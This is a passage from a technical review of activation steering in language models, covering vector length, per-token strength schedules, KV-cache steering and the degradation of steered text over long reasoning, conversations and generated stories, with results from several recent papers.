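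To find out where the models represent the concepts, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the whole activation, on the activation scaled to length 1, and on the length alone. Discarding the length changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes on length alone scored between 45 and 58 per cent, close to guessing. For SST-2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5 per cent on the whole activation, 92.4 per cent on the scaled activation and 53.4 per cent on the length alone.

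An activation's length carried little information about the concepts, even where it varied widely. At the steering layer, the length at the last prompt token had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 per cent of the average in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53 per cent in Gemma. Natural activations therefore don't all lie on one sphere. Spherical steering preserves the length of each activation.

### Effects on text prediction

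A probe can't show whether changing an activation's length is harmless. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore measured perplexity on 200 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions. Because people wrote the passages, this perplexity doesn't measure the quality of the model's own writing.

Matched addition and spherical steering gave the activations the same direction, but only spherical steering preserved their length. The two methods had similar results at low alignment. At high alignment, spherical steering usually had much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy, so preserving the length made the damage worse in this comparison.

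At every strength, adding a fixed vector worked about as well whether or not the activation was then rescaled to its original length. At high strength, fixed-angle rotation had much higher perplexity than rescaled addition, even though both preserve length and had the same average alignment. How the rotation varies between tokens therefore matters too.

One possible reason is that in Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have an exceptionally long activation. Adding a vector of length 50 at right angles to an activation of length 1,000 turns it by only 2.9 degrees, while a fixed-angle rotation turns it as far as any other activation. If later tokens depend on that first activation, turning it could do unusual harm. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test this explanation.

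They isolated the effect of length with scaled spherical steering, which keeps the direction fixed and multiplies the length by β. The table shows average perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the average gain on the concept tasks in percentage points.

| Alignment γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1.0 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Gain, β = 1.0 | Gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
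| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At an alignment of 0.7, making the activation 20 per cent longer (β = 1.2) reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8. This length gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons at that alignment. An even longer activation might have done better, but none was tested. The extra length had only a small effect on the concept tasks.

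But a model whose perplexity is 83.5 times normal is still badly damaged. Weakening the steering works far better than lengthening the activation. An alignment of 0.3 improved performance on the concept tasks more than 0.7 did, and perplexity was only 1.7 times normal. At 0.3, the activation's length hardly mattered.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length determines how much information an activation can hold, so a longer one can keep more of the original content alongside the concept. This is hard to reconcile with Norm, because multiplying by β enlarges the concept and the original content equally, and Norm then removes the difference in length before the next layer processes the activation. Alternatively, layers may compute poor updates from an activation with an unusual direction, and these updates may disturb a longer activation less. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

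In a further test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the activation's length and alignment fixed and turned the rest of it by about 11 degrees. Perplexity was 22 to 23 per cent higher than with spherical steering. Turning it towards the main directions of natural variation did more harm than turning it in random directions. If distance from the activation manifold caused the harm, the random directions should have done more, because natural activations vary most along the main directions. Loss of the original content explains the result better, though the result comes from only two runs of each kind.

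### Whether to preserve length

Some support for preserving length comes from experiments that changed other things at the same time. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) combines every steering method with length preservation, limits on activation values and a penalty on repeated words, because addition can make text incoherent or repetitive. Using all three together doesn't show what length preservation contributes.

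Direct comparisons between rotation and addition are more informative. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a study of safety steering, length-preserving rotation protected models against harmful prompts better than a matched additive update. You and colleagues also compared rotation without their gate to addition, at strengths that reduced the variety of the activations equally. Rotation scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions. However, this advantage may not come from preserving length, because rotation and addition also turn individual tokens' activations by different amounts. Ordinary and rescaled addition gave nearly identical results, which also suggests that preserving length isn't the cause.

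Preserving length is therefore a reasonable default for moderate steering, where it makes little difference, but it is not a safeguard for strong steering. An experimenter who needs a large change in direction should set length separately and try values somewhat above the original. Given these results, the denoising correction of Luo and colleagues probably did not improve fluency merely by restoring length.

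## Steering every token of a long answer

Most of the damage described so far occurred in short texts, often no longer than about 100 words. An essay or a worked solution can take thousands of tokens, and experimenters who follow Panickssery and colleagues add the steering vector at every one.

### How a steered token affects later ones

Suppose a model has written "Yesterday I went to the", and an experimenter adds a wedding vector to the activation of "the" at layer 13. The model then writes "wedding" instead of "office". Because "wedding" is now part of the model's input, whatever follows has to fit a sentence about a wedding, even if the experimenter stops steering.

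The change also passes through the key-value cache, where the keys and values of "the" above layer 13 reflect the steered activation. A token ten words later may attend to "the" and pick up some wedding content, even if the model had still written "office".

Steering every token can make both effects build up, but the effect through the cache is limited. Attention retrieves a weighted average of the stored values, with weights that sum to 1. If steering has shifted some tokens' values by a fixed amount, and those tokens receive 30 per cent of the attention, the average shifts by 30 per cent of that amount. Steered tokens receive more of the attention as the answer grows, but the average can't shift by more than the values themselves. A token that picks up wedding content also passes it on to later tokens, but only through a higher layer, so the chain ends at the last layer. The effect through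 the text has no such limit, because every word the model writes enters again at the bottom layer, and one odd word can lead to an odder one for as long as the model keeps writing.

An experimenter can isolate the cache's effect by running a finished answer through the model twice, with and without steering. The text is the same both times, so any difference at a later, unsteered token must come from the cache. *VERS* (2026), whose method steers reasoning models only at paragraph breaks, reports this test on 789 answers averaging about 2,450 tokens. Steering a break typically changed the probability of the next token several hundredfold. For other tokens, the median ratio between the probabilities in the two runs was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. The altered cache therefore had very little effect on later tokens. Steering every token might give a different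 result, because all the answer's keys and values above the steered layer would then be altered.

Steering can also harm generation in ways that a single run of the model hardly reveals. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how sensitive behaviour is to changes in the steering vector along each direction, and removes the most sensitive directions from the vector. This barely changes the vector's direction or length, yet open-ended answers improved in all 25 conditions tested, across three tasks and three model families. This could be because small errors grow from token to token, or because some directions do disproportionate harm at each token without any growth.

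### Repetition and truncation collapse

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's open-ended answers fail under strong steering. It covers seven behaviours relevant to alignment and gives a numerical criterion for each of two failures, repetition collapse, in which the answer gets stuck in a loop, and truncation collapse, in which it breaks off early.

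Collapse set in abruptly, and when it did depended on the behaviour and the direction of steering as well as the strength. If a strength of 2 is safe for one behaviour, −2 may not be, and 2 may not be safe for another behaviour. Steering only the early tokens of an answer reduced collapse and kept the intended effect.

Text the model has already written can help cause a loop, because language models tend to continue patterns. If steering makes "wedding" more likely and the model has just written it three times, the repetition makes a fourth "wedding" even more likely. An answer can end prematurely without any such repetition. A model ends an answer by choosing a special token, and if steering gives that token a probability of 2 per cent at every step, the chance of reaching 100 tokens is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent, and the chance of reaching 300 is about 0.2 per cent.

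In this calculation, the risk per token never rises, so longer answers fail more often only because they contain more tokens. A higher failure rate in long answers is therefore weak evidence that damage accumulates. Better evidence would be a risk per token that rises later in the answer, among answers that haven't yet failed. Steering only the early tokens should help whether or not damage accumulates.

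Strong steering also causes loops in ordinary writing tasks. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries of dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. High steering strengths consistently produced repetition and invented facts. Prompting alone preserved the quality of the summaries but gave weaker control. Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control.

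But steering more tokens doesn't always lower the maximum usable steering strength. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports this maximum for difference-of-means vectors, judged by when the text became corrupted.

| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| Every output token | 50 | 80 |
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
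| Every token | 3 | 3 |

In both models, the limit for steering every output token was the same as the limit for steering one prompt token. If each steered output token added to the damage, the limit for steering all of them should have been lower. Both limits are round numbers chosen by inspection, though, so the true limits could differ moderately. The models were much more sensitive to steering every prompt token. This may be because it alters everything the model has stored about the question, or because it includes the first token, whose activation vector can be exceptionally long.

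### Setting the strength at each token

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) proposed an early remedy in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. They steered an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B towards another language, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style, using a different vector for each token position in the answer. For the fifth token, for example, they took the difference between the model's activations at that token when the prompt contained examples with the target attribute and when it contained examples without it. They averaged this difference over 30 pairs of prompts and added the result to the outputs of the attention heads.

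They began with simple schedules. One steered only the first token of the answer and another steered every token equally. A third reduced the strength in a straight line over an answer of M tokens:

αᵢ = α_max(1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

Steering only the first token mostly failed, except for safe and formal answers, which the model gave by default. When asked in English to name two desert biomes, the model was supposed to answer in Italian. Steering produced the first word, "Due", which is Italian for "two" but also an English word, and the model continued in English with "to the arid climate".

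Constant steering worked at moderate strength, but at a strength of 4 the model produced Italian words in a nonsensical order. The declining schedule kept most of the effect with less disruption. No single strength suited every attribute. Chinese needed stronger steering than Italian, French or Spanish, while even weak steering disrupted the style experiments.

Dynamic Activation Composition therefore chooses the strength from the model's own predictions. At token i, it computes the next-token probabilities pᵢ without steering and qᵢ with steering at strength 2. It keeps only the most probable tokens from each and sets

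αᵢ = min(KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ), 2)

KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over the possible tokens. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the unsteered model gives "Two" a probability of 0.9 and "Due" 0.1, and steering swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9 ≈ 1.76, so the method steers almost as strongly as it can. A few Italian words later, the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens might be 0.8 and 0.2 without steering and 0.9 and 0.1 with it. The divergence is now 0.04, so the method hardly steers.

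Scalena and colleagues combined attributes by calculating a separate strength for each and adding both vectors. They paired each of the four languages with either unsafe or informal answers. In most cases, their method gave the best balance between the attributes and fluency. When they put examples in the prompt instead, the answers were in the target language but mostly lacked the other attribute. The calculated strengths usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens, so two large vectors were rarely added together for long.

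Scalena and colleagues measured fluency by how much steering raised the model's perplexity on answers that the unsteered model had written with examples in its prompt. This measure misses errors that build up in the steered model's own writing, so the fluency results deserve some caution. In the biome example, the nonsensical Italian had a penalty of 5.09, while the fluent answer that slipped into English had a penalty of 26.75. The sample answers are also only a sentence or two long, so the experiment is better evidence about the start of an answer than about pages of text. The method is also slow, because each token requires extra runs of the model.

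*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) also adapts the strength, but bases it on where the input lies within the normal range of activations. It reports coherent text without collapse.

### Steering that fades or stops

A fixed schedule avoids the extra runs. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder feature for step-by-step reasoning. Constant steering could make the model repeat "Since" over and over. Xie instead reduced the strength with each token t, counted from 0:

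αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

The constants ω and k set how fast the steering strength falls. With a starting strength of 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength is 75 at the second token, 4.8 at the fifth and 0.8 at the ninth. Xie describes a decline to about 1 after eight or nine tokens. Xie also rescaled each steered activation to its original length.

With this schedule, steering outperformed difference of means on school mathematics. These solutions usually take a few sentences, so most of each one is almost unsteered. Xie reasonably compares the effect to adding a guiding word to the prompt, so the result is little evidence of how to maintain an attribute that would otherwise fade. For instructions such as writing in lower case, Xie kept the strength constant.

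Zhu and Zhu (2026) took early stopping to its limit in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Their method, Prefix Steering, steers only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. They compared it with steering throughout the answer in two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They steered towards refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem.

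The maximum length was 512 tokens for the first three behaviours, 1,024 for the knowledge test that measured side effects, and 4,096 for mathematics. Short steering often kept much of the intended effect and lost less accuracy than continuous steering, although continuous steering was more effective in some cases. The mathematics test is the most informative about length, because the model had to work through the problem before it reached the part where the format mattered. However, a solution could be much shorter than the 4,096-token limit.

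Refusal can persist through the text alone. After Zhu and Zhu steered one prompt token, the model wrote "Sorry" and continued with a refusal. The format of a final answer is harder to explain this way, since the working before it doesn't have to reveal the format. The cache seems more likely to carry the effect there, although the steered model may also have written its working differently. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

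Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, failed to change the answer's language by steering only the first token. The choice of behaviour may explain much of the difference. Chat models already tend to refuse harmful requests and to write politely and positively, so they may need steering only at the start, whereas an English question continues to favour English throughout the answer. This explanation doesn't fit the plain answer format, because the models seemed inclined to put mathematical answers in a box, and brief steering could still override that tendency.

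The choice of strengths may also have favoured brief steering over continuous steering. Zhu and Zhu tested additive strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length. The best strength for continuous steering could easily lie between 0.1 and 1, where they tested nothing. Brief steering can use a much higher strength without ruining the text, so the wide gaps between tested strengths may have hurt its results less.

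They also worked out how much stronger brief steering has to be. Suppose continuous steering adds λv to every token in a set S, and brief steering adds βv to one token j in that set. If aᵢ is the attention that a later token pays to token i, the two have the same combined effect on the retrieved values when

β = λ (Σ aᵢ) / aⱼ

where the sum runs over S and the attention weights stay unchanged. If five steered tokens receive half the attention and token j alone receives a fifth, β is 2.5λ. With 128 tokens that receive equal attention, β is 128λ. In OLMo 3 7B, this formula gave the closest match among the strengths they tried. It concerns only the output of attention, however, and ignores what the model writes in the meantime. The best strength for behaviour can be quite different.

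On the same model, Zhu and Zhu compared short steering with Dynamic Activation Composition and with two gradual schedules. One declined in a straight line and the other followed

αₜ = α₀e^(−t/128)

This leaves 37 per cent of the initial strength after 128 tokens and about 2 per cent after 512. Some of these alternatives controlled the behaviour better, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy. A simple cutoff is therefore a sensible starting point when accuracy matters most.

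### Steering a random subset of tokens

Steering can also continue to the end of an answer without affecting every token. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi and colleagues make a random choice for each token:

hₜ' = hₜ + mₜαv

where mₜ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, they steer about half the tokens. They call this Stochastic Token Steering, or Bernoulli sparse steering, after the name for a random choice between two outcomes. They tested it on reducing toxicity and on adding fear or sadness in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

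In Llama, steering half the tokens kept more than 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. For the emotions, steering 70 per cent of the tokens kept more than 75 per cent of the effect, which may be little better than proportional. The toxicity result could mean that few tokens need steering, or that steering half of them already removed nearly all the toxicity there was to remove.

The researchers also tried deciding at random, once per text, whether to steer the start of the prompt (its first 32 or 64 tokens). At p = 0.5, steering random tokens produced about twice as much fear in Llama as the 32-token version. This isn't good evidence against early steering, because the 32-token version leaves half of the texts unsteered, which roughly halves its average effect compared with steering every text.

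*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives figures for the damage. They steered Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions.

| Tokens steered at random | Perplexity | Repeated three-word sequences | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 1% | 91% |
| 20% | 25.6 | 2% | 88% |
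| 50% | 30.2 | 4% | 81% |
| 80% | 39.9 | 9% | 70% |
| All | 41.2 | 9% | 68% |

Steering half the tokens caused about 40 per cent of the rise in perplexity that full steering caused. If each steered token made the next one more easily damaged, damage should grow faster than the number of steered tokens. There is a hint of this between 50 and 80 per cent of tokens steered, but the figures are too uncertain to establish it. Two language-model judges preferred half-steered answers to unsteered ones in 50 and 52 per cent of comparisons, and fully steered answers in only 43 and 45 per cent.

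Steering randomly chosen tokens at a fixed strength also reduces the total amount added. Steering half the tokens at strength 2 adds as much as steering all of them at strength 1, so the better fluency may come from weaker steering. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength rises as they steer fewer tokens, which fits this explanation. A comparison at equal total strength would show whether the unsteered tokens help the model recover. The choice of tokens does matter, though, since steering the half of the tokens least aligned with the target kept perplexity at 24.5.

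### Editing the cache once

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, don't steer the activations of the answer at all. Their method, cache steering, lets the model read the prompt normally and then changes the stored key and value of one prompt token at each layer l:

Kₗ' = Kₗ + cₖSₗᴷ

Vₗ' = Vₗ + cᵥSₗⱽ

Here cₖ and cᵥ are strengths, Sₗᴷ is the difference in mean keys, and Sₗⱽ is the difference in mean values. The researchers computed these differences between prompts whose worked examples contained step-by-step reasoning and prompts whose examples contained only the answers. After the edit, the model writes the whole answer without further intervention.

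The researchers argue that cache steering keeps small changes from compounding. In ordinary steering, a change made at one layer passes through all the later layers and into later tokens, where the experimenter adds the vector again, so small changes can add up to oversteering. Cache steering changes stored results that the model won't process again, so they expect they can edit every layer without one edit amplifying another.

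The argument is right that nothing adds the vector again at each token, but its effect can still build up somewhat. A new token's activation carries the edit from one layer to the next, where it is edited again. The token's stored keys and values also reflect the edit. The edit also changes what the model writes, so its influence can grow through the text.

Belitsky and colleagues tested the method on six small instruction-tuned models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. The table averages their accuracy figures over the six models. The models generated answers by picking the most probable token at each step. ARC-Challenge covers science, GSM8K covers school mathematics, CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and PIQA covers physical common sense.

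| Test | Unsteered | Prompt to reason step by step | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.9 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K | 49.1 | 50.9 | 49.6 | 49.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 56.8 |
| PIQA | 65.9 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 67.5 |

Cache steering beat activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and test, usually by a few points or less. The exception was GSM8K, where each method did better in three models and cache steering did not change the average compared with no steering. When the researchers sampled answers at random instead, cache steering lowered accuracy on GSM8K in five of the six models. These school problems need several steps of working, so compounding should have hurt activation steering more there than on the other tests, although the solutions are still short compared with an essay.

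Cache steering changes keys and values rather than the activation itself, and it also changes a different number of tokens and layers than ordinary steering does. Any of these differences could account for a two-point gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate compounding as the cause. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the text became repetitive or less fluent as it went on.

A direct test would be to edit the cache after every new token and compare the result with a single edit. If repeated edits caused the same collapse as ordinary steering, repetition would be the cause. In Prefix Steering, Zhu and Zhu changed an ordinary activation at one token, and the model also lost less accuracy than with continuous steering. This is some evidence that the benefit comes from intervening only once, whether in the cache or in the activations.

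## Long reasoning, twenty-turn conversations and text fed back to the model

Most answers in the previous experiments ended within a few hundred tokens. Three experiments from 2026 tested much longer text, with reasoning of several thousand tokens, conversations of twenty replies and stories of up to a million tokens. Such long texts can deteriorate even without steering, because an instruction can lose its influence and mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Experimenters therefore have to compare steered text with unsteered or prompted text of the same length to measure how much damage steering causes.

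### Shortening a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often check the same result several times. In *VERS*, Ihor Vitenko tried to steer a model away from checks that don't change the answer.

Vitenko built the steering vector with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. In one solved competition problem, Vitenko found the 35 paragraph breaks just before a doubt such as "Wait" or "But". The description of the activation at each break ended with a prediction of the text to come. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the derivation continues, then rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions. The steering vector is the average difference between the rebuilt activations.

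While Qwen3-1.7B reasoned about a new problem, VERS added this vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. The added vector had the same norm as the activation. This would be extremely strong steering if applied at every token, but paragraph breaks make up only about 3 to 5 per cent of the tokens.

The table compares VERS with prompting the model to solve problems concisely and not repeat itself. MATH-500 contains harder problems than GSM8K. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

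| Test | Unsteered accuracy | Tokens saved by VERS | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved by the prompt | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 | 34.9% | −0.09 |
| MATH-500 | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.05 | 23.9% | −1.75 |

VERS saved more tokens than the prompt did and lost more accuracy on both tests. The unsteered model solved 63 per cent of a set of 322 harder GSM8K questions. The prompt raised accuracy on these questions by 2.6 points, while VERS left it about the same.

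Steering lowered scores more on harder problems. On MATH-500, the drop was zero at the easiest of the five levels and 8.2 points at the hardest. Vitenko also tested four models on 128 competition problems, mapping the steering vector into the larger models and choosing a new strength for each.

| Qwen3 model | Unsteered accuracy | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |
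| 8B | 72.7% | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 76.6% | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 83.4% | 22.5% | −5.6 |

### Lost checks and broken text

Steering could lower accuracy by disturbing the model's activations or by removing checks that the model needed. Vitenko's experiments weren't designed to separate these causes, but two comparisons suggest that the missing checks are the cause. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same breaks, didn't lower accuracy on MATH-500. Vitenko also left the activations alone and instead banned the words that usually introduce a doubt, again at the same breaks. The smallest model then used 12.6 per cent fewer tokens but lost 6.5 points on the competition problems, almost as much as it lost with steering.

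Useful checks are rare and hard to exempt from steering. In 1,000 unsteered solutions, only 1.8 per cent of the doubtful passages turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41 per cent left a right answer unchanged. Vitenko trained a classifier to predict from the activation whether a useful check was coming, and switched the steering off where it predicted one. The classifier was fairly accurate, with an 84 per cent chance of ranking a break that came before a useful check above one that did not. But using it preserved no more of the model's accuracy than switching the steering off at random breaks, and it saved fewer tokens.

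Steering also caused more familiar kinds of damage. The smallest model switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its solutions to the competition problems. When Vitenko raised the strength in the largest model to twice the activation's length, 39 per cent of its solutions reached the token limit, which *VERS* attributes to loops. Reversing the vector was worse: at a strength equal to the activation's length, it made the smallest model's answers more than three times as long, and 55 per cent reached the limit.

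### No fading by the fiftieth paragraph

Vitenko counted doubts by their position in the text to see whether the effect changed during an answer. The counts come from an earlier run on 120 mostly easy questions, which used a closely related vector and steered at every paragraph break. Without steering, 39 to 47 per cent of paragraphs after the fifth began with a doubt. With steering, the share was at most 0.5 per cent in every group of paragraphs up to the fiftieth. Repetition fell as the steered answers went on.

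The count includes only English expressions of doubt, so it misses checks in Chinese and checks that begin without such a phrase. Steering also shortened the answers, so the steered answers that reached a fiftieth paragraph may be unusual. The result is still good evidence that a vector can keep working when an experimenter applies it dozens of times, at least if most tokens remain unsteered. The result also fits the cache test in the previous section, where steered paragraph breaks hardly affected the tokens between them.

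### Removing the variation that concepts share

Steering every token of a conversation is a harder test. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues expected a vector to do less harm if it contained less irrelevant content. For example, if most of the training texts about weddings are formal, a difference-of-means vector contains formality as well as weddings, and steering with it adds both.

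Their method, contrastive covariance steering, compares the target concept with many others. It first computes the average activation for each concept and takes the average of those averages as a centre μ. For each concept c, it then measures how the activations h are scattered around the centre:

S_c = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

Next, it subtracts the average scatter S̄ of the other concepts from the scatter S of the target:

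A = S − rS̄

The weight r sets how strongly the method avoids directions in which the other concepts also vary. The k leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target's scatter most exceeds that of the others. The method projects the difference between the target's average and μ onto those directions to get the steering vector.

Suppose activations have two numbers, the first for wedding content and the second for formality. Relative to the centre, wedding texts average (3, 4), with variances of 1 and 4 and no correlation between the two numbers. Texts on other subjects hardly vary in wedding content but vary widely in formality, with an average scatter of 1 and 100. With r = 1,

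S = [10, 12; 12, 20]

A = [9, 12; 12, −80]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The leading eigenvector of A is about (0.99, 0.13), and projecting (3, 4) onto it gives (3.47, 0.46). The vector keeps its wedding content and loses nearly all of its formality.

Xenos and colleagues checked this by adding an irrelevant topic to the training data. For each of ten AxBench concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic. Without the projection, the vector from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and the AxBench score dropped from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the cosine was 0.07 and the score was 0.543, or 88 per cent of the method's score with the natural mix.

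The table gives single-reply scores, out of 2, on 50 AxBench concepts.

| Model | Unsteered | Difference of means | Contrastive covariance | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.03 |

The new method scored about twice as high as difference of means but below prompting. Some of its lead over difference of means came from extra tuning, because Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, while the only setting to tune in difference of means is the strength. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, the new method scored between 0.61 and 0.70, still well above difference of means.

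### Twenty replies in a row

The conversation test used Qwen3-8B and five AxBench concepts, including islands, textures and negative art criticism. For each concept and method, the researchers ran six conversations of twenty replies, with up to 300 tokens per reply. The user's turns began with an ordinary request and continued with a fixed list of follow-up questions that made sense only in light of the earlier replies. The steered keys and values stayed in the cache throughout.

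A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for concept and for fluency, and a reply counted as usable if both ratings were at least 1. The table gives percentages of replies, averaged over the first three turns and the last three.

| Method | On-concept, start → end | Fluent, start → end | Both, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
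| Difference of means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Prompting | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Unsteered | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The prompted replies stayed fluent, but the concept gradually disappeared from them. With difference-of-means steering, the concept appeared about as often at the end as at the start, but the text collapsed, mostly into repetition. Unsteered Qwen3-8B stayed fluent to the end, so steering must have caused the loss of fluency. Even with the new method, one reply in six was no longer fluent by the end.

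Its lead over prompting is uncertain. Each final percentage is based on 90 replies from 30 conversations, so 80 and 71 per cent differ by only about eight replies, and all the replies concern the same five concepts. The criterion is also lenient, because a fluency rating of 1 allows noticeable errors and Xenos and colleagues didn't rate whether later replies answered the question. The judge's fluency ratings are imprecise too. In a separate study of single replies, they had a correlation of only 0.19 with human ratings, partly because the people rating them gave most replies the top mark.

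### Strengths chosen on the first reply

Xenos and colleagues tuned every steering method on the first reply and kept those settings for the whole conversation. This could have put the competing methods at a disadvantage, because a steering strength that is safe for one reply may ruin the text after twenty.

The settings from their single-reply experiment suggest that it did. For four of the five concepts in Qwen3-8B, the best strength for difference of means was 0.9 or 1.0 times the activation's length, and for the fifth it was 0.2. The new method needed only 0.5 to 0.7. A vector as long as the activation and at right angles to it turns the activation by 45 degrees, while one 0.6 times as long turns it by 31. If the conversations used the same strengths, difference of means was close to collapse from the start, which fits its 65 per cent fluency in the first three turns. Choosing strengths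 by scoring whole conversations would probably have led to weaker settings and a smaller decline.

Weaker settings probably wouldn't have changed the ranking, though. Even at these strengths, difference of means put the concept into only about half of the early replies, and weaker steering would usually reduce that share. Only 36 per cent of its early replies were usable, so it would have finished far below 80 per cent even if that figure hadn't declined at all. The new vector's main advantage seems to be that it can express a concept at a strength that doesn't ruin the text.

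### Concepts that fade

*DIAL* (2026) gives a reason for the decline under prompting. As a conversation gets longer, the model attends less to an instruction it received only once. A vector added at every token doesn't depend on attention to an old instruction, so one might expect its effect to weaken less.

But steering can also fade. *DIAL* describes a trained method that steers every token, and tests it by joining the ten AxBench requests for each concept into one conversation. From the second turn to the tenth, the overall score averaged 0.65 lower than when the model received the same requests separately. By the tenth turn it was 0.75.

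The training had used only single replies. When half of the training requests came after one to four earlier turns on unrelated subjects, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation. This suggests that much of the fading came from contexts longer than any in training, rather than from a general limit on how long steering can last. A good score on single replies is also weak evidence of how well steering will work at the tenth turn, even for a method that doesn't make the text collapse.

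### A story that continues from its own text

In the two conversation tests, a user's questions interrupted the model's writing. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which the model writes without a user. Llama-3.2-3B was given the opening paragraph of *Typhoon*, Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer in a storm, and continued the story in passages of up to 150 tokens, each following from the last 10 to 100 passages. A system prompt instructed the model to keep the story on the ship, keep to Conrad's characters and write only third-person prose.

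The story was supposed to follow the weather in the novella. An artist on the team rated each of the 529 paragraphs from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane), and the ratings became the target for successive passages. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations on 74 calm and 117 stormy paragraphs. Wei and colleagues compared four methods:

- no steering;
- prompting, with a description of the target weather before each passage;
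- static steering, which uses the layer and strength that came closest to the target weather in short trials;
- adaptive steering, which writes eight passages with different settings and keeps the one whose activations best match the target, according to a linear probe.

A language model then classified each passage as degenerate or not. A passage was degenerate if its language was incoherent or repetitive, if the story left Conrad's world, or if it was written in a chatbot's voice, for instance apologising or refusing to continue. The table gives the results for runs of 529 passages and, for runs of all lengths, the rank correlation between the target and the probe's reading of the text.

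| Method | Degenerate passages | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | – |
| Prompting | 44% | 0.36 |
| Static steering | 65% | 0.80 |
| Adaptive steering | 58% | 0.96 |

The 0.96 is partly circular, because the same probe selected the passages. But when the artist rated a sample of shuffled passages, the correlation with the target was still 0.88 for adaptive steering, compared with 0.29 for prompting. Steering controlled the weather far better than prompting, but it also produced more degenerate text.

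Half of the unsteered passages were degenerate, so most of the degeneration in the steered runs can't be attributed to steering. Static steering raised the share of degenerate passages by 15 percentage points and adaptive steering raised it by 8. Stories drifted away from the ship under all four methods, but incoherent language increased most under static steering, and the chatbot's voice appeared almost only in the steered runs.

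These percentages are rough and may be too low, because a second language model later rejected 140 of 501 passages that had passed the first judge and several automatic checks. Some passages counted as degenerate are readable. For example, a fluent scene in a hospital counts as a failure when the story should be at sea.

### How the story amplifies damage

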